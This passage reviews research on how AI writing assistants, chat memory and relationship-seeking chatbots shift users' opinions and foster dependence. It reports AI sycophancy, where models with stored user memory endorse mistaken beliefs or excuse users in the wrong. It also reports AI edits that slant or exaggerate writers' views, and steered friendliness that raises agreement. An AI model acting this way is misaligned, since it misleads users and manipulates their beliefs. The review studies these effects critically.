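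Biased scanning requires only that people see the suggestions. When asked for an opinion, people draw on the arguments that come to mind, and a writer who has just seen reasons for standardised tests will recall those more easily than reasons against. This would explain why opinions also shifted among people who accepted no suggestions. But the fixed list should then have had the same effect, and its weaker influence counts against this explanation, unless arguments are easier to remember when they appear mid-sentence. If biased scanning is the cause, the shift should also shrink once people have had time to think of opposing arguments, but neither experiment followed people for long enough to test this.

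The suggestions may also replace the writer's own search for things to say. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people straight after they had written about social media with a slanted assistant, and played back a recording of each session to help them remember it. Many said that when they stopped to think, a suggestion appeared and they began judging it instead. If they broadly agreed with it, or just liked the prose, they kept it and then added examples from their own lives. One person, who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Two said they eventually pressed tab without reading the whole sentence.

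Bhat and colleagues then analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, so the analysis covers the same people and is not a replication. Participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 of those seconds. If people who wrote alone had been shown suggestions whenever they paused long enough to trigger one, the suggestions would have been on screen for only 72 seconds. Participants with the assistant therefore seem to have spent at least 37 seconds reading and judging its suggestions.

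The suggestions also affected which topics participants wrote about. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97, which would raise the share of people mentioning a topic from 20% to about 50%. When only the words participants typed themselves were counted, the odds rose by a factor of 1.65, which would raise the same share from 20% to about 29%.

These ratios can't show that the suggestions caused the choice of topic, because a language model continues what the writer has begun. Someone who starts a sentence about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. The randomly assigned groups give better evidence. Compared with people who wrote alone, the group with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, the group with the favourable one wrote more about making connections around the world, and both covered a narrower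 range of topics.

The explanation that suggestions replace writers' own search for ideas fits more of the evidence than the others do. It accounts for the effect on people who accepted no suggestions, since they still spent their pauses judging the assistant's points. It also fits Jakesch and colleagues' finding that essays leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence, instead of drifting towards it as arguments accumulated. And it explains why people felt in control, because they decided whether to accept each suggestion, though they didn't choose which ones they saw.

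This explanation accounts less well for people who argued back. Two of the interviewees said that suggestions they disliked made them want to write the opposite, and someone who writes an essay rebutting an assistant should finish with a firmer opinion. The explanations are also compatible, because a writer can take an idea from a suggestion, elaborate on it and then infer an opinion from the result. An experiment could help to separate them by showing some people suggestions that they cannot accept. If their opinions moved as far as everyone else's, pressing the key to accept a suggestion would matter little.

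### Whole paragraphs and their readers

Many people ask a chatbot for a finished paragraph instead of accepting a few words at a time. They could correct anything that misstates their opinion, but they seldom do. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political proposals each. The participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph, and the participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

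They edited the AI's version only 23% of the time, and mostly lightly. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. In just over half of those cases, they said this was because the AI had expressed their opinion better than they had.

The researchers then showed the paragraphs to 10,017 other people without telling them that AI had written some. They left out the AI versions that writers had liked less than their own, since people would be unlikely to send those. The table shows how readers' impressions of the same writers differed, on scales of 0 to 100.

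| Readers' impression | Change with AI's version |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were better educated and richer. Most writers were happy to seem clearer but did not want to seem more extreme. The changes were roughly half as large when the AI started from a complete paragraph as when it had only a rating or a list of reasons, so an assistant that adds a few words to a draft may distort less.

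Warnings also failed in a follow-up with 669 new writers, some of whom had to dismiss a notice saying, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Those writers edited the AI's text no more often than the others and liked it no less. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help either. It worked better to generate several drafts and use the one that a trained model predicted would distort the writer's position least. This roughly halved the added extremity, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%, so a company that wants people to use its assistant has little reason to reduce the extremity. Readers associate seeming confident with seeming extreme, which makes it hard to remove one and keep the other.

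Among another 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions 1.4 points more than paragraphs the writers wrote alone. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions most, and not significant where it had changed them little. Röttger and colleagues see this as a sign that the distortion causes the persuasion. But they also found that the AI changed impressions most when the original was weak, so part of the 2.9 points may come from comparing AI-assisted text with poor human paragraphs.

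### Whether everyday assistants lean

In all three experiments on autocomplete and opinion, researchers instructed the model to take a side. An ordinary assistant may influence opinions less. When Jakesch and colleagues gave their model a single hidden instruction at the start, it switched to the writer's side whenever the writer argued strongly against its assigned position. They had to insert a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the model from switching. An assistant without such instructions may mostly suggest text that matches the writer's own opinion.

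Other evidence suggests that models have a consistent political lean. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) gave eight models realistic writing requests, such as for a blog post or an essay, on 212 political issues. Each model took one stance in at least half of its answers on more than 70% of the issues, and the models largely agreed with one another. On 20 issues where the researchers compared the models' stances with American voters' opinions, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

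The 70% figure overstates the slant because it counts consistent neutrality as a stance. GPT-4o-mini had a majority stance on 180 issues, but that stance was for or against on only 111 of them. Some of those were subjects like domestic violence, on which few people want a balanced essay. The models also date from 2024, and the requests didn't include an opinion for them to follow.

Editing is a harder test, since the writer has already taken a position. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve social media posts while preserving their meaning. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years before dropping it. Despite the instruction to preserve meaning, the models pushed the posts in particular directions, which were mostly the same across companies. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's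 *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, the edits leaned towards gun control and legalising marijuana, and against the death penalty.

Some of this may reflect a generally positive tone rather than a political leaning. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable on five of six topics in one set, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. That resembles the added optimism British readers noticed, but it would not explain a push against the death penalty.

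Assistants may also blunt opinions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote about whether money buys happiness, and the share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on AI than among those who had no AI. This seems to contradict the British finding that AI makes people sound more extreme. A likely reason is that the British writers had to state a position first, which the model could then strengthen. The 2026 comparison also involved only about 70 people.

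Even a consistent lean might be too small to matter in a single post. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out whether it could build up in a social network. Each person's opinion, from 0 to 100, is a weighted average of their original view, with weight s, and the views their contacts appear to hold, with weight 1 − s. An AI system edits every post and moves the opinion in it a fraction p of the way towards the AI's own neutral point, n. In the simplest case, where everyone starts at the same opinion x and has the same s, opinions settle at

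[s·x + (1 − s)·p·n] ÷ [1 − (1 − s)(1 − p)].

Suppose everyone starts at 50, the AI's neutral point is 70 and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way there, so one edit moves a post at 50 by 2 points. If people give their original view a weight of only 0.2, opinions settle at about 55.7, a shift nearly three times as large as that from a single edit. If they give it a weight of 0.8, opinions settle at about 50.5. A small lean therefore builds up only among people who are easily swayed by their contacts. The model assumes that nobody notices the edits or corrects for them.

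We also don't know how long the effect on writers themselves lasts. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only shortly after the writing task. Most of the effect of a persuasive chat disappears within months, and the effect of one assisted essay may fade too. But some people write with an assistant every working day, while few debate an issue like fracking with a chatbot that often. No experiment has tested whether the effects of small suggestions add up over months.

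## Assistants that remember and adapt to the user

The writing assistants in those experiments worked mostly from the draft on the screen. Many chat assistants now also personalise what they say, by storing facts about the user and using them in later conversations. One worry is that a company or campaign could use those facts to aim arguments at a particular person. Another, for which the evidence is stronger so far, is that an assistant with no persuasive purpose may increasingly confirm what the person already thinks.

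### How ChatGPT's memory works

When a user tells an assistant something, software normally saves some of the text and shows it to the language model again later, without changing the model itself. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps that memory systems share. An extraction step turns a conversation into short notes, a retrieval step finds the notes relevant to a new question, and a formatting step inserts them into the model's input.

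OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food. ChatGPT may take that into account when they ask what to have for lunch.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Saved memories are details that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that it saved unprompted. A newer version of the memory feature keeps a broader summary and updates it continually. ChatGPT looks for personal context when this is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching the whole history for every reply.

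Users can read the summary, correct it or ask ChatGPT what it remembers. A reply may also list the sources that contributed to it below the text, such as a past chat or email. Removing a fact is harder because it can exist in several places.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The original chat, file or email |
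| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | Any saved memory made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Deletes the summary and turns memory off | The remembered information in the summary goes | Past chats |
| Opens a temporary chat without personalisation | That chat neither uses nor creates memories | Everything already stored |

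OpenAI warns that the summary may leave things out and that the list of sources may not show everything that shaped a reply. A user can therefore correct a wrong fact fairly easily, but is unlikely to notice when a remembered opinion has influenced an answer. The user can make a rough comparison by asking the same question in a temporary chat without personalisation, although replies to the same question usually differ anyway.

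### A flood barrier and a friendly assistant

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested whether using a person's background makes an assistant more trusted and persuasive. The 407 British participants gave their line of work or field of study and their hobbies in a questionnaire rather than over months of chats. They then read about Harborview, a fictional city at risk of flooding, where experts had assessed a planned flood barrier and recommended setting money aside for its risks. This would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

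Participants then questioned an assistant running on GPT-5.4. It argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, drawing on the same counterarguments for everyone. The case was invented, so neither side was right and participants had no earlier opinion to defend.

The researchers randomly varied two features of the replies. Warm replies opened with a greeting that praised the question and included emojis, while neutral ones did neither. Contextualised replies opened with a statement that the explanation would draw on the person's background, then used analogies and terms from it. A teacher, for instance, might have read a comparison with a school budget.

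After the chat, participants decided again, updated their confidence and rated two kinds of trust from 1 to 7. Emotional trust meant feeling secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant. Competent trust, despite its name, meant seeing the assistant as honest, unbiased and having integrity, not as knowledgeable about its subject.

| Assistant | Emotional trust | Competent trust | Fall in confidence in experts | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
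|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no background | 4.60 | 5.09 | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, uses background | 4.44 | 4.80 | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, no background | 4.56 | 4.87 | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, uses background | 4.47 | 4.79 | 8.2 points | 56% |

Neither feature significantly changed either kind of trust, although participants noticed both, rating the warm replies as warmer and the contextualised ones as more personal. The standard errors imply that, on average, neither feature raised trust by more than about a third of a point. These results don't support Morrin and colleagues' idea that memory makes a source seem more reliable, though an assistant that repeats what someone typed a few minutes ago may not feel like one that knows them.

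The plainest assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. After adjustment for personal characteristics, adding warmth alone weakened this effect by 7.7 points, and adding background alone weakened it by 7.6. If these reductions in effect had added up, the assistant with both features would have left people about 3.5 points more confident in the experts. Instead, their confidence fell by about 8 points, which was not significantly different from the fall with the plain assistant. The difference of nearly 12 points between the expected and actual results is the interaction between the two features.

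Yazan and colleagues suggest several explanations, none of which they tested. Praise and personal references may have looked like sales tactics. The analogies made each reply about 21 words longer without adding information about the budget, so they may have diluted the arguments. Personal references may also suit a friendly assistant but seem odd from a neutral one.

The interaction could easily turn out smaller in a repeat of the experiment. Its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 21 points, and the sample was large enough to reliably detect only interactions somewhat bigger than the one found. Effects that barely reach significance in such conditions tend to be overestimates. The conclusion that neither feature made the assistant more persuasive is therefore safer than the conclusion that tailoring backfires unless the tone is warm.

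Participants' decisions hardly differed between the four versions. Overall, 57% of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the chat, and 9.5% of those who had rejected it approved it. Yazan and colleagues see this as deference to an AI over experts. But every participant talked to the assistant, and it always spoke last. A human critic, or a page listing the same counterarguments, might have changed as many decisions.

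Competent trust and emotional trust were also related to persuasion in opposite ways when the analysis accounted for both. People who found the assistant more honest moved further from the experts, while those who felt more comfortable relying on it moved less. People rated their trust after making the decision, so changing their minds may have affected how much they trusted the assistant.

### Do personal details improve an argument?

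The best-known evidence that personalisation aids persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person defended a randomly assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

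When GPT-4 had personal details about the people it debated, the odds that they ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human without those details (confidence interval 26% to 161%). Salvi and colleagues calculate that this makes GPT-4 the more persuasive of the two 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22% compared with humans, which was not statistically significant. Human debaters gained nothing from having the details, though they had little time to read and use them.

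These comparisons don't show how much the details helped GPT-4, because the debates behind the 81% figure differ in both the opponent and the information. That requires comparing GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a significant difference between the two (p = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found a calculation error and replaced that result in *Author Correction* in September 2026. The corrected estimate is that the details raised the odds by 49%, with an interval from −3% to 128% (p = 0.07). Converted in the same way as before, personalised GPT-4 would do better than the ordinary version about 60% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 69%. The estimate still favours personalised GPT-4, but the difference is no longer statistically significant.

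Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with far more people and estimated a difference of only 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). They tried three methods. One gave the model the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. Another trained the model on conversations that came with this information plus nine demographic and political facts. The third used a second model, trained on the same kinds of information, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. The conversations moved opinion by about 8 points or more, and none of the methods added more than 1 point. Personalisation therefore contributed roughly a twentieth of the effect.

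The two results are compatible. If opinions have a standard deviation of about 20 points, an advantage of 0.43 points would raise the odds by about 4%, which is just inside Salvi and colleagues' interval of −3% to 128%.

The personal details may also have been more useful in the debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to be selective about its arguments. They found little difference in style between the personalised and ordinary versions, and suspect that the details affected which issues GPT-4 raised. In a nine-minute chat, a model can raise many more issues, and participants may reveal what matters to them as they argue, so personal details may help most in short messages. No experiment has tested this by varying both the length of the replies and the information about the user.

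The setting could also explain part of the difference. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' study had to argue for a side, which tended to strengthen their support for it except when they debated personalised GPT-4. Personalised GPT-4's advantage may therefore come partly from preventing people from convincing themselves. This would have mattered less in the British chats, where nobody had to defend a position. The advantage over human debaters was also not significant on topics where opinions were strongest.

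Researchers also disagree about which personal facts are worth using. An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring political messages to readers' demographic attributes did not make the messages more persuasive. Teeny and Matz, as summarised by Yazan and colleagues, argue that such tailoring will fail if people don't attach much importance to those attributes, and that personality or moral values would be better targets. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that their finding didn't show that personalisation cannot work, and said it might be a lower bound. The 2025 experiments partly answered the objection, because the models could use people's own reasons for their opinions. But the experiments did not test personality, or the kind of detail an assistant might collect over a year of conversations about someone's work, health and family.

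Some studies can't measure the effect of personalisation because every participant receives it. Yazan and colleagues point out that this was true of the DebunkBot trial, where every persuasive conversation was tailored. They also cite election research by Lin and colleagues as a warning. In three of its experiments, a post hoc analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. But a fourth experiment compared chatbots that did and did not personalise their replies, and found no significant difference.

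### Memory and agreement

In experiments on tailored arguments, researchers give the model a position to defend. When the model has no assigned position, stored information about the user can shift it towards the user's position, making it more sycophantic.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten situations adapted from a Reddit forum. In all ten, the forum had judged that the person telling the story was in the wrong. Each model answered without any information about the user, with a student's full chat history, or with a short memory profile made from that history. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't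 even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no information | Change with full chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

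In three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues think may matter more than the information itself. They had to build their own profiles because companies don't offer researchers direct access to their memory features. The results for GPT 5.1 show that memory doesn't make every model more agreeable.

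Students also compared explanations of political issues that two of the models wrote with and without the students' chat history. The history brought the explanations closer to a student's views only when the model could infer the student's politics. When the inference was very accurate, the shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The students may not have discussed politics much in the chats, and Jain and colleagues expect stronger mirroring after more than two weeks of chatting.

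Memory can also distort the record of a conversation. Bensal and colleagues generated chats in which a user held a mistaken belief, then asked models a related question with a known answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the answer that the user's mistake implied. When GPT-5.2 saw the whole chat, it switched on 5.7% of moral questions. When it saw only notes made by one of three commercial memory systems, the rate rose to between 18% and 41%, depending on the system. On questions about science and medicine, the rate was 1.1% with the whole chat and 2.6% to 3.7% with the notes.

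The main cause seems to be the extraction step, which tends to record what the user believes and drop the assistant's correction. If a user thinks that antibiotics cure flu and the assistant explains why they don't, the note may record only the user's belief. The next conversation then starts with the error and without the explanation. With the Mem0 system, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken belief (44%) or criticised it (42%). It fell to 7% when the user accepted the correction.

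When a user had been right and a model initially wrong, the same systems' stored notes also led the model to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of moral questions and 38% to 43% of science questions. Memory made models follow users whether they were right or wrong, and more readily on moral questions, perhaps because models have less firm knowledge there to weigh against a user's opinion.

Estimates of how often memory causes excessive agreement vary widely. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models, with GPT-5.2 lowest at 59%. These figures don't describe everyday use, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept the ones that also made other models fail. They also asked each question three times and counted a failure if any reply was sycophantic.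 Memory did contribute to the failures, which fell substantially when the researchers turned it off.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), probably gives a more typical figure. The researchers tested 14 models with 3,298 messages from invented users and counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. Putting a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This increase was smaller than in Jain and colleagues' study, possibly because the messages were designed to invite agreement, so a model could go along with the user even without the profile.

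Longer conversations alone don't seem to increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that long, impersonal analytical text slightly reduced it, while a conversation with a different invented person increased it. Jain and colleagues found that unrelated conversations made three of their five models 5 to 15 points more agreeable. ChatGPT had generated these conversations, which covered factual information and writing tasks and revealed nothing about the students. The conversational format may therefore encourage agreement even when the content is irrelevant.

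In 2025, after an update made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI acknowledged that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase (quoted in Willison, 2025). Later tests strengthen the case that memory generally increases sycophancy, though they mostly use simulated memory and invented users instead of ChatGPT's own memory feature.

Tailored arguments and replies that confirm a user's beliefs would affect the user differently. Suppose a user is 70% convinced that a colleague is trying to undermine them. An assistant with a persuasive goal might use its stored information about the user to lower that figure to 40% or raise it to 90%. An agreeable assistant has no such goal, but it may raise the figure to 80% by repeating the suspicion back to the user. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) adds that memory can make this effect last, because the user no longer has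 to state the belief for it to affect the next reply. Persuasion experiments would largely miss this effect, since they measure movement towards a position that the researchers chose.

None of these tests of memory measured whether the agreeable replies changed what users believed. A model that agrees more could plausibly make people more certain of their views, but testing this would require a separate experiment in which the same people use an assistant with and without memory over several weeks.

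Simply using less memory isn't a good solution. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving models only the memories that closely matched the question. The strictest setting cut sycophantic failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories properly from 20% to 97%. Bensal and colleagues had more success changing what the system stores. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's, or a summary of the whole exchange, substantially reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts.

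## A month of daily use: two randomised trials

A ten-minute conversation can change someone's opinion, but emotional dependence takes repeated use to develop. It means feeling distressed without a system and feeling a need for it, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Over time, people may also tire of a manner they liked at first. Most of the experiments described so far, including those on voice, lasted a single session and couldn't detect either change.

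Dependence matters for manipulation because people who need something are usually easier to influence. Someone afraid of losing a friend may lend that friend money against their better judgement, and a user who feels the same way about a chatbot might accept its advice for similar reasons. This is an inference from human relationships, and neither of the two trials below reports a test of it. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue that people may perceive deeper relationships with AI systems as these become more personalised and better able to act for themselves, though this is also an argument rather than an experimental result.

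### Text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

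The researchers measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that seems compulsive or unhealthy. Participants held 31,857 conversations, slightly more than one per person per day.

The researchers have published two versions of the results. In the March 2025 version, people who used a voice chatbot seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but these advantages faded among heavy users. A summary by the MIT Media Lab links personal conversations to more loneliness but less dependence at moderate levels of use, and non-personal conversations to more dependence, especially among heavy users.

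The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), appeared that October. It reports no significant effect of the assigned channel or type of conversation on any of the four outcomes, although people and chatbots behaved differently across the groups. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

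### Why the results changed

The likely reason is how the first analysis treated time. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that voice was associated with better wellbeing "when controlling for usage duration". The researchers assigned the channel at random, but participants decided how long to chat, and the channel may have affected that decision. Comparing people who chatted for similar lengths of time can therefore create differences that the channel didn't cause.

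Suppose 300 people type and 300 talk, 100 in each group are lonely, and neither channel changes how lonely anyone feels. The only effect of voice is that 30 lonely people who would have typed briefly talk for a long time instead.

| People compared | Lonely people in the text group | Lonely people in the voice group |
|---|---|---|
| Light users | 70 of 240 (29%) | 40 of 210 (19%) |
| Heavy users | 30 of 60 (50%) | 60 of 90 (67%) |
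| Everyone | 100 of 300 (33%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |

The voice seems to protect light users from loneliness, but the advantage reverses among heavy users. This resembles the pattern in the March version, yet the voice has made nobody more or less lonely. The comparison in the bottom row is correct because random assignment made the two full groups alike. The numbers are invented, so they show only how the early result could have arisen.

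The revised result is more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the channel has no effect. With 327 people per channel, the 95% interval for the difference between two channels extends about 0.15 standard deviations either side of the estimate, before any adjustment for starting scores. The trial would probably have detected a large effect of voice on dependence, but would usually have missed one of 0.1 standard deviations. It also didn't test whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, since everybody used one.

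### The heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice

The companion paper by Phang and colleagues also covers use of ChatGPT outside the trial. For three months, they followed around 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, in which a single model both takes in and produces speech. Anyone who ranked among the mode's top 1,000 users by number of messages on a given day joined the group and stayed in it. The researchers compared this group with a random sample of the mode's users.

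To protect privacy, a language model read the conversations and labelled them for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Most conversations were neutral or practical. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, and the heaviest users showed more signs of dependence. An average across all users would therefore be a poor description of the people most at risk.

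The researchers also surveyed users in November 2024 and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely than the others to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. People chose whether to respond. The survey also appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while the voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many people who used only the phone app.

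In an earlier check of 398,707 conversations, most of the emotional labels appeared 3 to 10 times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. But these people had chosen whether to speak or type, and someone who wants company may prefer to talk, while someone who wants help with a spreadsheet will probably type. When Fang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no significant difference in loneliness or dependence. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since emotional language in a chat isn't the same as dependence on the chatbot, but the gap between them is a good reason not to read the 3-to-10 figure as an effect of voice.

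### Does heavy use make people lonely?

Heavy use was linked to worse outcomes in both the trial and the usage data, but there are at least three possible explanations. Chatting may make people lonelier, perhaps by taking time away from friends. Lonely people may chat more. Or something else, such as a breakup or a move to a new city, may cause both loneliness and heavy use. Random assignment can't show which explanation is right because Fang and colleagues didn't assign the amount of use. They also found that people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it were more dependent on it, but the cause of that link is uncertain for the same reason.

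PsyPost reports on a year-long study in which 26% to 30% of participants said at any given point that they used chatbots for social purposes. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated afterwards. The researchers accounted for major life events, including breakups and relocations. The results suggest that isolation and chatbot use may each increase the other, though a change the researchers didn't measure could still be causing both.

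The best evidence that using AI can itself do harm comes from a trial in France. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen group of participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. This group ended up lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the others, and they ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the sample as 12,365 people and reports that the chatting group rated their conversations as more pleasant than the control group rated theirs.

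These results show the direction of the effect more clearly than its importance. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers expected 8,000 people to finish, which would let them detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations. An effect of that size is hard to notice in any one person's life. Participants also counted their own days of use, and the researchers never saw the conversations.

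The trial also can't separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of dwelling on one's problems every day. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, told Osmonbekov that some conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". If so, keeping a diary might have had the same effect.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which students texted another student, used a chatbot or kept a journal. Only those who texted another student felt less lonely at the end, even though the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students who had used the chatbot were also less likely to keep up the habit afterwards than those who had texted a person, so two weeks of use doesn't seem to have created a strong desire to continue.

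### Turning friendliness up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship, whereas Fang and colleagues varied the channel. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 3,534 British adults. They use "relationship-seeking" to mean showing personality, humour and emotion, claiming to have had human experiences, revealing more about itself over time and taking an interest in the user's life.

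The obvious way to make a chatbot friendlier is to tell it to be friendly, but users can undo this by asking it to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal calculations with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers add at one layer. If *h* is the model's own list and *v* is the steering vector, the model continues its calculation with

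*h* + λ*v*,

where λ (lambda) sets the dose. A positive λ pushes the model towards relationship-seeking, a negative one pushes it away, and zero leaves the model as it was.

To find *v*, the researchers had language models write thousands of situations with two possible replies each, one relationship-seeking and one reserved. They then trained the vector on 15,896 examples. During training, a program randomly added or subtracted the vector, and adjusted its numbers until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the reserved reply more likely. For example, if a user mentions a bad day at work, adding the vector should make the model more likely to sympathise and share a story of its own, while subtracting it should make the model more likely to list practical steps.

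Steering was harder to override than a written instruction. When a user in simulated conversations asked for a change of style, for instance to talk "like we're close friends", the steered model moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models that followed written instructions moved by about 4 points.

As a side effect, raising λ from −1.5 to 1.5 increased the model's score on a sycophancy test from 36.9% to 88.6%. The trial used a narrower range, but the friendlier versions were probably still more willing to agree with users. Differences between doses may therefore reflect agreement as well as warmth.

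### Who talked to what, and for how long

The main trial enrolled 2,028 people and used Meta's Llama 3.1, with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Each person talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional and personal lives or British policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. About 90% finished, and dropout didn't differ between the groups.

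In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later. This shows whether the effects of one session last, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the single-session study or the month-long one, so comparisons between the two studies are weaker than comparisons within each.

### Liking it less, wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may want to keep playing long after it stops being fun. Kirk and colleagues tested whether the same split could appear with a friendly chatbot. After each conversation, people rated how engaging and likeable it was. At the end of each week, they rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", the researchers' main measure of attachment.

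The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two reserved ones. Scores are averages over the month, except those in the last row, which people gave at the end. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus reserved |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
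| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

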